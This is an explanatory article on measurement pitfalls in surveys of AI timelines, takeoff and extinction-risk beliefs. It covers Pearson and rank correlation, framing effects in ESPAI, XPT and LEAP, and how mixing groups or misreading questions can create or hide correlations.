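# Measurement pitfalls in studying how AI risk beliefs co-vary

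## What does it mean for beliefs about AI risk to go together, and how is it measured?

Researchers have surveyed scientists about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2009, and more recently have surveyed skilled forecasters and the general public. Most of these surveys ask when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, or how likely it is to end in disaster. People who follow the debate often assume that the answers go together, so that someone who expects advanced AI within a decade will also expect it to improve explosively and be very dangerous, while someone who thinks it is a century off will worry little about the rest. Survey data can seem to confirm this when nobody's beliefs are linked, and can also hide a link that exists.

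Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts about all of these topics in one short questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected AI to reach superintelligence less than 30 years after it reached a high level, and they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. Both figures describe the experts as a whole, so they don't show whether those who expected the fastest progress also expected the worst outcomes.

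### Timelines, takeoff and risk

A timeline estimate is a person's stated date, or probability by a date, for AI reaching a defined level of ability, and it can depend heavily on the definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though the two sound nearly equivalent. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies long-range prediction, asked panelists to forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that artificial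 general intelligence (AGI) exists, with AGI defined by performance in mainly non-physical jobs. The median expert forecast was 2050. A person with one settled view of the future could give a different date for each of these three questions.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Grace and colleagues measured expectations about takeoff by asking how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI and 30 years after. The median answers were 10% and 60%.

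A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe outcome, informally called "P(doom)". A conditional risk estimate is the same probability assuming that advanced AI gets built. The difference matters for any claim about which beliefs go together, because an unconditional estimate with a deadline depends partly on when the person expects advanced AI. Suppose two people both think that advanced AI, once built, would have a 20% chance of causing a prompt catastrophe. One gives a 90% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100 and the other gives 30%, so their risk estimates for 2100 are 18% and 6%. The person who expects advanced AI sooner reports a higher risk, even though the two agree about how dangerous the technology is.

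In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspected that answers might be correlated because people first settle on a general feeling of doom and then let it determine their answers to particular questions. He was prompted by a survey of climate experts in which those who expected severe damage and had little faith in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering, the reverse of what he had expected. For AI, he listed nine questions, including the length of timelines, the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of enforcing good governance, and said it was his "vague impression" that many people's answers to them are correlated.

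Some of those links would be reasonable. Early arrival leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason to think it more dangerous. Other links might reasonably run in the opposite direction from the package. Heninger says the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano seems to think that short timelines go with slower takeoff. A correlation between two answers therefore doesn't show that anyone is reasoning badly. Heninger argued that it would be odd for all nine answers to move together, given how much people disagree about which of them should.

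### Correlation on five invented respondents

Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two answers rise and fall together across people. Suppose five people each estimate how many years away HLMI is and how high the risk is.

| Respondent | Years to HLMI | Risk estimate | Years, distance from average | Risk, distance from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 40% | -20 | 22 | -440 |
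| Ben | 10 | 20% | -15 | 2 | -30 |
| Carl | 20 | 10% | -5 | -8 | 40 |
| Dina | 30 | 15% | 5 | -3 | -15 |
| Eli | 60 | 5% | 35 | -13 | -455 |
| Average or sum | 25 | 18% | | | -900 |

The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, starts from each person's distance from the average on both questions. Multiply the two distances for each person and add up the products, which gives -900. Then divide by the largest size that sum could have had, given how spread out the answers are:

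r = -900 / √(1,900 × 730) = -0.76

The figures under the root are the sums of the squared distances for years and for risk. The minus sign means that more years go with less risk. If people who expect HLMI soon also tend to think it dangerous, the result is negative when the timeline is in years, but it would be positive if the question had asked for the probability of HLMI by 2040. Comparing surveys therefore requires checking how each one asked about timelines.

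Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the values, not their sizes. Ana has the earliest date and the highest risk, and Eli has the latest date and the lowest risk. Only Carl and Dina break the pattern of later dates going with lower risk, so the correlation is -0.90.

The choice between the two measures matters in practice because timeline answers include extreme values. Some respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues wrote "never", which the researchers recorded as 100,000,000 years. They found that the exact figure made little difference to their analysis, but a single value that large can dominate Pearson's correlation. If Eli had said "never", Pearson's correlation would change to -0.54. It would then barely move whatever dates the other four gave, because the differences among those dates would be tiny compared with 100,000,000 years. The rank correlation would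 stay at -0.90.

Neither number shows whether people fall into clusters, which are groups whose answers resemble each other and are separated by a gap from everyone else's. The five respondents above have a strong correlation but no obvious clusters, and their answers spread along a slope. In a hypothetical group of six other people, three expect HLMI in 10, 20 and 30 years and give risks of 40%, 50% and 40%, while the other three expect it in 70, 80 and 90 years and give risks of 5%, 10% and 5%. The correlation across all six is -0.95, but within each cluster it is exactly zero. The whole correlation comes from the difference between the clusters, so once you know someone's cluster, knowing their date doesn't help you predict their risk estimate. Both patterns can produce a strong correlation, so you have to plot the individual answers to tell them apart.

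### Errors in an average and errors in a correlation

How a survey error affects a correlation depends on whether the error differs between people and whether it affects both of a person's answers at once. A large error may therefore leave the correlation unchanged, while a modest one badly distorts it. The next table shows the same five people's answers under three different errors. Each cell gives years to HLMI, then risk.

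| Case | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eli | Average | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5, 40% | 10, 20% | 20, 10% | 30, 15% | 60, 5% | 25, 18% | -0.76 |
| Wording adds 10 years for everyone | 15, 40% | 20, 20% | 30, 10% | 40, 15% | 70, 5% | 35, 18% | -0.76 |
| Three people misread the date question | 35, 40% | 10, 20% | 5, 10% | 30, 15% | 45, 5% | 25, 18% | +0.08 |
| Beliefs before two of them read the news | 20, 25% | 10, 20% | 20, 10% | 30, 15% | 45, 20% | 25, 18% | 0.00 |

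In the second row, a quirk of wording makes everyone's answer ten years too late. The average is therefore also ten years too late, but the correlation is unchanged because each person's distance from the average stays the same. Doubling everyone's number of years would not change the correlation either. A uniform shift in risk estimates also leaves it unchanged, unless some answers hit a limit. If every risk estimate were lowered by ten points, Eli's could fall only from 5% to zero, and the correlation would change slightly, to -0.67.

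In the third row, the original answers are the true beliefs, but three people misread the question. Ana thinks it is about when machines will have replaced workers, and answers 35 instead of 5. (Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this misreading with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption.") Carl and Eli picture a system that handles only office work, and each answers 15 years too early. The mistakes cancel in the average, which is still 25 years, but the correlation disappears.

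In the reverse case, the last row shows the five people's real beliefs, with no correlation between date and risk. On the morning of the survey, Ana reads an alarming article, which makes her date 15 years earlier and raises her risk estimate by 15 points. Eli reads a dismissive one, with the opposite effect. The researcher then collects the original answers in the top row. Their averages are again correct to the decimal, but the morning's reading produced their correlation of -0.76. This correlation is an artefact, a pattern that comes from the method or occasion of study and not from what people believe.

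A line of algebra covers all three cases. Call the error in a person's date *e* and the error in the risk estimate *f*. Covariance is the sum of products from the first table divided by the number of people, and it splits into four parts:

cov(date + e, risk + f) = cov(date, risk) + cov(date, f) + cov(e, risk) + cov(e, f)

An error that is the same for everyone has no covariance with anything, so the last three terms are zero. When people misread a question for reasons unrelated to their views, those terms tend toward zero in a large sample, but the errors still spread the answers out, which increases the denominator and pulls the correlation toward zero. With only five people the terms need not be small, and Ana's misreading causes most of the distortion. When an error affects both answers, the final term does not shrink to zero however many people take part. In the news example, that term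 accounts for half of the -900. The rest arises because the two articles happened to push Ana and Eli in the direction of their existing views.

### Who the surveys asked, and what they were for

Most of this discussion draws on five sources of data. The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The same institute runs the Longitudinal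 Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 date above, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) describes two surveys, one sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and the other to 135 safety and governance researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found what he interprets as two worldviews.

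Field studied how beliefs go together and reports correlations between pairs of answers. For timelines, he asked when we *should* build AGI, not when respondents expect it. People who think a technology is dangerous will want it later, so a correlation between that answer and worry about catastrophe is close to what anyone would predict, and it doesn't show whether worried people expect AGI sooner.

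The organizers of the XPT wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-range accuracy is related to long-range forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) mainly reports a contrast between groups: specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) notes that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear threats. That fits a general pessimism about the world, but it fits equally well with some people habitually writing 5% where others write 0.1% for anything they consider unlikely, which would be an error shared across answers.

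ESPAI has questions on all three beliefs and far more respondents, but Grace and colleagues designed it to find out what the field as a whole expects, and they checked it accordingly. They compared the gender, region, seniority and workplace of 369 people who responded with those of 589 who did not. They also compared authors from the two original conferences with authors from the venues added in 2023, and randomly varied the wording of questions to see how far the combined forecast moved. These checks are sensible for an average, but a sample could pass all of them and still have the wrong correlation between timelines and risk. Grace and colleagues do not report that correlation.

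Anyone can calculate the correlation between two answers, since the anonymized data are public, but the survey's design limits how many people answered both questions. To keep the survey short, respondents receive random subsets of the questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology correctly points out that the smaller pool answering each question is still an unbiased sample. That works well for averages, but a correlation can only use people who answered both questions. Heninger spot-checked three pairs in the 2022 data and reported that they "didn't look correlated". One pair was the chance of extinction through loss of control over AI and the chance of HLMI within ten years. Only 162 people answered that extinction question in 2022, and about half of all respondents received the version of the timeline question that asks for a probability by a given year, so the comparison used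 about eighty people at most.

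## How far do answers move when the wording changes?

ESPAI gives each respondent a random subset of questions, which makes it awkward for studying correlations but well suited to studying wording. When AI Impacts puts two versions of a question to two random groups of researchers, the groups should hold much the same beliefs, so a large difference between their answers must come from the versions. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is put rather than what it asks about. In experiments on AI forecasts, framing effects have ranged from nothing measurable to a factor of nearly a million.

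### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about FAOL, which covers every occupation. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones, so achieving HLMI should also achieve FAOL, or nearly achieve it. Yet in all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare, the date by which respondents gave FAOL a 50% chance was more than sixty years later than the equivalent date for HLMI.

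| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The researchers calculated these dates by taking three year-probability pairs from each respondent, fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The 2023 figures rest on 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The 2016 figures rest on 259 and 97, and the paper gives that year's FAOL date as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another. Even the newest dates are three years old, so they are useful here as evidence about wording, not as a guide to what researchers expect now.

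The choice of question can change the apparent trend as well as the forecast date. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved about 25 years later. Researchers therefore appear to have barely changed their expectations if we look only at HLMI, but to have become much more doubtful if we look only at FAOL.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Half of the people who answered about FAOL gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their contribution to the 2116 date, 93 years ahead, comes from extrapolating well beyond their answers. But the gap also appears at the 10% mark, where no such extrapolation is needed. There, FAOL was 14 years away and HLMI was 4, a ratio of 3.5. At the 50% mark, they were 93 and 24 years away, a ratio of 3.9.

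Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for this. If the two questions describe the same event, the whole gap is a framing effect. In the 2024 preprint, they also list several reasons why respondents might have treated the questions as different, some of which fit the other results better than the rest.

Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who answered about FAOL may have been allowing for wars or other disasters. The HLMI forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, which puts it at roughly 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is 10%. For disruption alone to turn 30% into 10%, respondents would have to be very pessimistic, seeing about a two-in-three chance of something stopping AI progress before 2037.

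Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read about occupations and only mental work when they read about tasks, but two results from 2023 don't suggest that they expected robotics to hold back automation. Respondents that year gave a 50% chance that within 17 years a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house. When AI Impacts asked them to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77).

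People may also have taken FAOL to mean that machines have actually replaced workers, despite the instruction not to. The phrase "full automation of labor" sounds more like an economic event than "high-level machine intelligence" does. The published answers don't show how many people read it that way.

Finally, just before answering about FAOL, people had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then when the job they expected to be among the last would be. Thinking about the hardest case first could easily push the date for all jobs later. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the dates for surgeons and AI researchers were also later than the date for HLMI. People seem to give later dates when they picture a whole job, with all its loosely defined responsibilities, than when they picture a task.

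AI Impacts varied the definition, the instruction and the preceding questions together, so its data can't separate their effects. Asking one group about full automation of labor (FAOL) without the four example occupations would show how much the examples matter. Asking some people about both FAOL and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would show whether they believe decades could separate the two.

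### A chance by a given year, or a year for a given chance

A second experiment avoids the problem of definitions because everyone answered about the same milestone. Some respondents said how likely the milestone was within given numbers of years (fixed-years framing). Others said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probabilities framing). AI Impacts randomly assigned half the respondents to each framing and kept each person in the same one throughout to limit confusion.

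In 2023, the 837 people given the fixed-years version of the question put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the 875 given the fixed-probabilities version put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

They don't explain it. One possibility is that many people are reluctant to write down high probabilities. The fixed-years version of the HLMI question asks about 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who answers 10%, 25% and 45% may feel they have given a moderate forecast, but a curve through those points doesn't reach 50% until after year 40. If you ask the same person when the chance will reach 90%, they have to name a year, and they will then put the 50% date some years before it.

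The researchers gave the two framings equal weight because nobody knows which one gives more accurate forecasts. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines answers to both, and using only one would have given 2040 or 2057, depending on the framing.

That 17-year spread is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The drop is still real, because AI Impacts used both framings in both rounds. When the researchers compared the two rounds using only the fixed-probabilities answers, the typical date was about 12 years earlier in 2023, far more than chance would produce. A bias that is the same in both rounds doesn't affect the difference between them, even if it makes both dates wrong.

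The researchers also estimated timelines without asking for a date. They asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This gives the HLMI answers only a little support, because individual areas such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do everything. The constant rate also doesn't account for acceleration, though 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

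### Percentages or odds

By far the largest effect comes from a survey of the public. As part of its work on the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate, as a percentage, the risk of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, it showed the same sample ten example probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and of a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

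| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Accounts of this experiment sometimes quote 15 million and sometimes 30 million, and both are correct because they come from different questions. The public's answers imply that extinction from AI is 6,000 times as likely as a person's death from lightning when given as percentages, but 100 times less likely when given as odds.

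Asking for odds instead of percentages also changes how groups compare. The median superforecaster in the XPT put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. The public's estimate was about five times as high when given as a percentage, but more than 100,000 times lower when given as odds. Only the percentage comparison is fair, since the superforecasters also gave percentages. Still, the reversal shows how much a ranking of groups can depend on everyone answering in the same format.

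The follow-up survey changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it doesn't show which change mattered. A list of examples that includes lightning and presidents may draw people toward tiny numbers, while an empty percentage box may draw them toward whole numbers between 1 and 99. To separate these effects, a researcher could show one group the same rare events as percentages and ask another group for odds after everyday examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

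Neither answer is necessarily what people really believe. Many of them may have had no number in mind before the survey, only a sense that extinction is possible but very unlikely. People usually use percentages for things like election chances and often use odds for things like lotteries, so "2%" and "1 in 30 million" could both be attempts to express that sense.

### Wordings that made little difference

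AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. These were the results in 2023.

| What the respondent estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
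| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median for loss of control is double the others, but the answers differ less than that suggests. Most people pick round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of the group gives 10% or more. Here, 47% of one group and 51% of the other did so, and that difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

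The average estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was higher than the average for extinction from AI in general, by more than chance would easily explain. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Grace and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2022, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI in general. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong may make disaster easier to imagine. The deadline of 100 years lowered the average only slightly, which could mean that respondents expect most of the danger to come this century, or that they paid little attention to the deadline.

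Respondents also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, and AI Impacts cites the agreement among the four questions as evidence that the result is robust. The means differed more, at 9% for the fourth question and 16.2% for the general extinction question. You would expect the fourth question to get higher answers, because it is conditional on HLMI existing and seems to cover a wider range of disasters. Having to split the 100% with four other outcomes probably lowered the answers.

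The clearest null result comes from a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. All 1,329 respondents saw a definition with four examples, and a random half also saw a fifth, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations (d = -0.03), where one standard deviation is roughly a typical answer's distance from the average. With this many people, an effect larger than about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction would be surprising. The test was weak, though, because adding a fifth example doesn't change the definition much.

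All three versions of the extinction question asked researchers for a percentage and gave no examples for comparison. The experiment with the public changed the answer format and added examples. Agreement among the three versions is good evidence that small changes of phrasing don't matter much, but weak evidence about what the same researchers would have answered if AI Impacts had asked them for odds.

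### The dispute over LEAP's progress scenarios

Researchers can also get the wording wrong when they describe a survey's answers. In its first wave in 2025, LEAP gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, but AI rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

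When the institute announced the results that November, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to both the question and this description of the answers.

The objection to the question was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and there was no option for anything less. Bouchard suspected that this would lead panelists to treat the slow scenario as the minimum and shift their other expectations upward. A LEAP author replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". Another defender, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, pointed out that panelists gave the slow scenario only 28%, which suggests that most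 of them didn't find it wildly ambitious. But the figure would also be low if the wording had pushed people toward faster scenarios. Bouchard correctly answered that you can't detect a framing effect from one version of a question. If AI Impacts had asked only about HLMI, nobody would know that asking about occupations adds 69 years to the forecast. But nobody has measured a framing effect in the LEAP question.

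The exchange showed that people read the scenarios very differently. Bouchard thought the slow scenario sounded like AGI or something close to it, while some panelists told the institute that AI had already reached that level. Such disagreement makes an average hard to interpret and can also distort a correlation.

The objection to the description was stronger, because the institute had asked for a share of the panel and reported it as a probability. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, works through the problem.

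Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognize it. If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to choose "rapid", because people disagree about what the scenarios mean. The share she should expect on average is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scores these forecasts by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average, so her best answer is 36%, not 23%. A panelist who has the same opinion of her colleagues but answers 23% must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

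Few panelists probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. Many probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the institute's original description was accurate for them. One superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misunderstood the question. The published 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. The institute defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas the panel's vote will be a definite number to score the forecasts against. Ezra Karger, its research director, added that several pieces of evidence support each of the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that the error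 doesn't undermine the rest of the report. But readers still can't tell from the new description what panelists meant by their answers. titotal suggested asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, then separately asking what they expect the panel to say.

LEAP's later waves are the better guide to what experts think now, although their wording needs care too. In the April–May 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 is conditional on this happening, as is the 75% chance experts gave of it happening by 2065. For someone whose answers matched these medians, the overall chance of AGI would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier date of 2047.

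The same wave repeated a question from the first one, which asked people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Since the same people answered the same question, this is better evidence of a real change of mind than any comparison between differently worded surveys. ESPAI has no results as recent, and AI Impacts says in its FAQ that even those from its 2024 round are "coming soon".

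### Are experts as easy to move as the public?

The experiment with odds tested college graduates, so its result may not apply to the experts whose risk estimates people cite. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the XPT's own participants had probably been affected less, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. Even a drop in experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 would be consistent with the employee's claim.

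AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels they should write a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are unlikely to be misreported tiny estimates.

This would have sounded just as convincing about the college graduates, whose median for extinction from all causes was also 5% but became 1 in 15 million when the institute asked differently. So either people can answer 5% without holding a firm belief, or the examples drew them away from a belief they did hold. AI Impacts makes a stronger point when it says that nobody has shown the odds to be the more reliable answer. It also says it knows of no other study that found a similar effect.

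Its other argument is that people who think a lot about AI risk should come across other unlikely events, and if such comparisons change minds, these people should lower their estimates. Their estimates don't appear to be lower. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. This is useful evidence, but Grace and colleagues themselves warn, about a similar comparison, that people may think more about AI because they are worried. Those who considered the risk negligible may have stopped thinking about it early.

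The experiments show that wording affects the answers of AI experts too. Researchers' predicted timelines doubled when AI Impacts asked for probabilities instead of years, and nearly quadrupled when it asked about occupations instead of tasks. AI Impacts lists this inconsistency first among the serious limitations of its survey. These effects are far smaller than the one in the public survey, but they come from different questions, so we can't tell from them which group is more sensitive to wording. Giving a random half of ESPAI's respondents the odds version, with and without the examples, would test this directly.

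Even a small version of the effect could reverse which group appears more worried. In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of ten and left the superforecasters' unchanged, the experts' median would fall to 0.3%, below the superforecasters'.

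## When does wording change a correlation and not only an average?

A uniform shift in answers leaves a correlation unchanged, so the 17-year gap between ESPAI's two timing formats is a problem only because half the respondents saw one format and half saw the other. Pooling the two halves can produce a correlation that neither has on its own. Even when everyone sees the same question, differences in how people interpret it and in their habits of writing down numbers can hide a correlation or create one.

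### Mixing people who saw different versions

Suppose a researcher asks whether people who expect HLMI late also expect some other milestone late. In truth the two answers are unrelated, each has a standard deviation of 20 years, and the fixed-years format makes both of them 17 years later. The fixed-years half of the sample then averages 8.5 years above the overall average on both questions, and the other half averages 8.5 years below it on both. The product of the two distances is 72 in each half, because two negatives also multiply to a positive. The combined sample therefore has a covariance of 72, although neither half has any. The variance of each answer (the standard deviation squared) also grows, from 400 to 472, so

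r = 72 / 472 = 0.15

In general, if a sample mixes two groups in shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the mixing adds this much covariance:

p(1 − p) × (gap between the groups' averages on one answer) × (gap on the other)

A standard deviation of 20 years is about right for most of the real answers. Adamczewski (2024) tabulated the unprocessed answers from ESPAI's 2023 respondents in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Those asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. A bell curve with its middle 70% in that range would have a standard deviation of about 21 years. But a few enormous answers raised the mean to 1,310 years, so anyone calculating this correlation would have to use ranks or cap the largest answers.

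A correlation of 0.15 is weak, but in a sample of 1,700 people chance alone would rarely produce one above 0.05, so it would look like a solid finding. The correlation arises because each respondent kept the same timing format throughout, whereas AI Impacts made its other random assignments independently of each other. If it had also assigned the format afresh for each question, people who gave a late first answer would be no more likely to give a late second one, and the artefact would vanish. However, switching formats might have led more people to misread the questions.

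Mixing formats affects the correlation between timelines and risk less. ESPAI's risk questions have no fixed-years version, and random assignment gives both halves the same average risk estimate, apart from chance. The risk gap in the formula is therefore zero, and mixing the formats adds no covariance. It does spread out the timeline answers, which would weaken a real correlation from -0.50 to -0.46.

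Mixing HLMI answers with FAOL answers would distort a correlation more. Adamczewski recommends combining them into a single headline forecast, partly because readers tend to pick one. Of the seven papers he found that quoted either date, six gave only the HLMI date. Combining them is reasonable for reporting an average, but the two dates are 69 years apart. If the answers to each question had a standard deviation of 20 years, an equal mixture would cut a correlation with risk from -0.50 to -0.25. Combining the three extinction questions would distort a correlation much less. Their means lie between 14.4% and 19.4%, and Grace and colleagues report standard deviations of 22 to 26 percentage points, so the differences in wording account for less than 1% of the variance.

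Groups can also differ in what they believe. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, and their median extinction risk was 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. Pooling the regions therefore associates earlier dates with higher risk, even if the two are unrelated within every region. But the Asian group made up 624 of the 1,609 people whose region Grace and colleagues compared, so if the averages differ by as much as the medians, the added covariance is about 0.24 × (-11) × 5 = -13, which produces a correlation of only -0.03.

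Combining survey years would shift the correlation the other way, again by only a few hundredths. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date came 13 years closer, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, so later dates would go with higher risk in the combined data.

Mixing two equally sized groups creates a correlation of 0.20 between two answers only if the groups differ by one standard deviation on both, and a correlation of 0.50 only if they differ by two. Gaps that large are unlikely between random halves of one survey. They are more plausible when a researcher recruits people from opposing camps, or from several professions as Field did.

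Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation separately within each group. If the correlation is absent in every group, mixing the groups produced it. To avoid splitting a small sample, they can instead subtract each group's average from its members' answers and then analyze everyone together.

### Random misreading

Random errors hide correlations. How much they hide depends on each question's reliability, the share of the variance in its answers that comes from real differences in belief. If people could answer the same question twice with no memory of their first answer, the correlation between the two sets of answers would equal the reliability. For two different questions,

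observed r = true r × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If both reliabilities are 0.5, random errors have doubled the variance of each answer, and a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.30.

Some misreadings in ESPAI are easy to spot. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 timing answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, because the chance that something has happened *by* a given year can't fall as the year gets later. They also discarded 117 answers whose probabilities added up to exactly 100%, from 67 people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people had probably divided 100% among periods of time.

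Other people who misread the question this way will have gone undetected. Suppose someone writes 10%, 30% and 60% for 10, 20 and 50 years, meaning a 10% chance in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 60% in the thirty after that. They should have given the chance by each deadline, which is 10%, 40% and 100%. But their numbers rise, so they look like an ordinary forecast and stay in the data unless the same person gives a falling sequence for another milestone.

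Fitting curves to the answers adds more error, because the curves Grace and colleagues use generally can't pass through all three of a person's points. Adamczewski estimates that the fit is extremely poor for more than 15% of the data. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve is at 99.98% there. When he replaced these curves with ones that match every answer exactly, the overall forecast hardly changed.

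That is reassuring about the overall forecast, where individual errors can cancel, but a correlation depends on getting each person's position right. The safest approach is to use the year that each person in the fixed-probabilities group wrote down for a 50% chance instead of the curves. This also avoids mixing the formats, but it drops half the sample.

Low reliability makes a failure to find a correlation hard to interpret. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.20, which Heninger could easily have missed in a spot check of eighty people.

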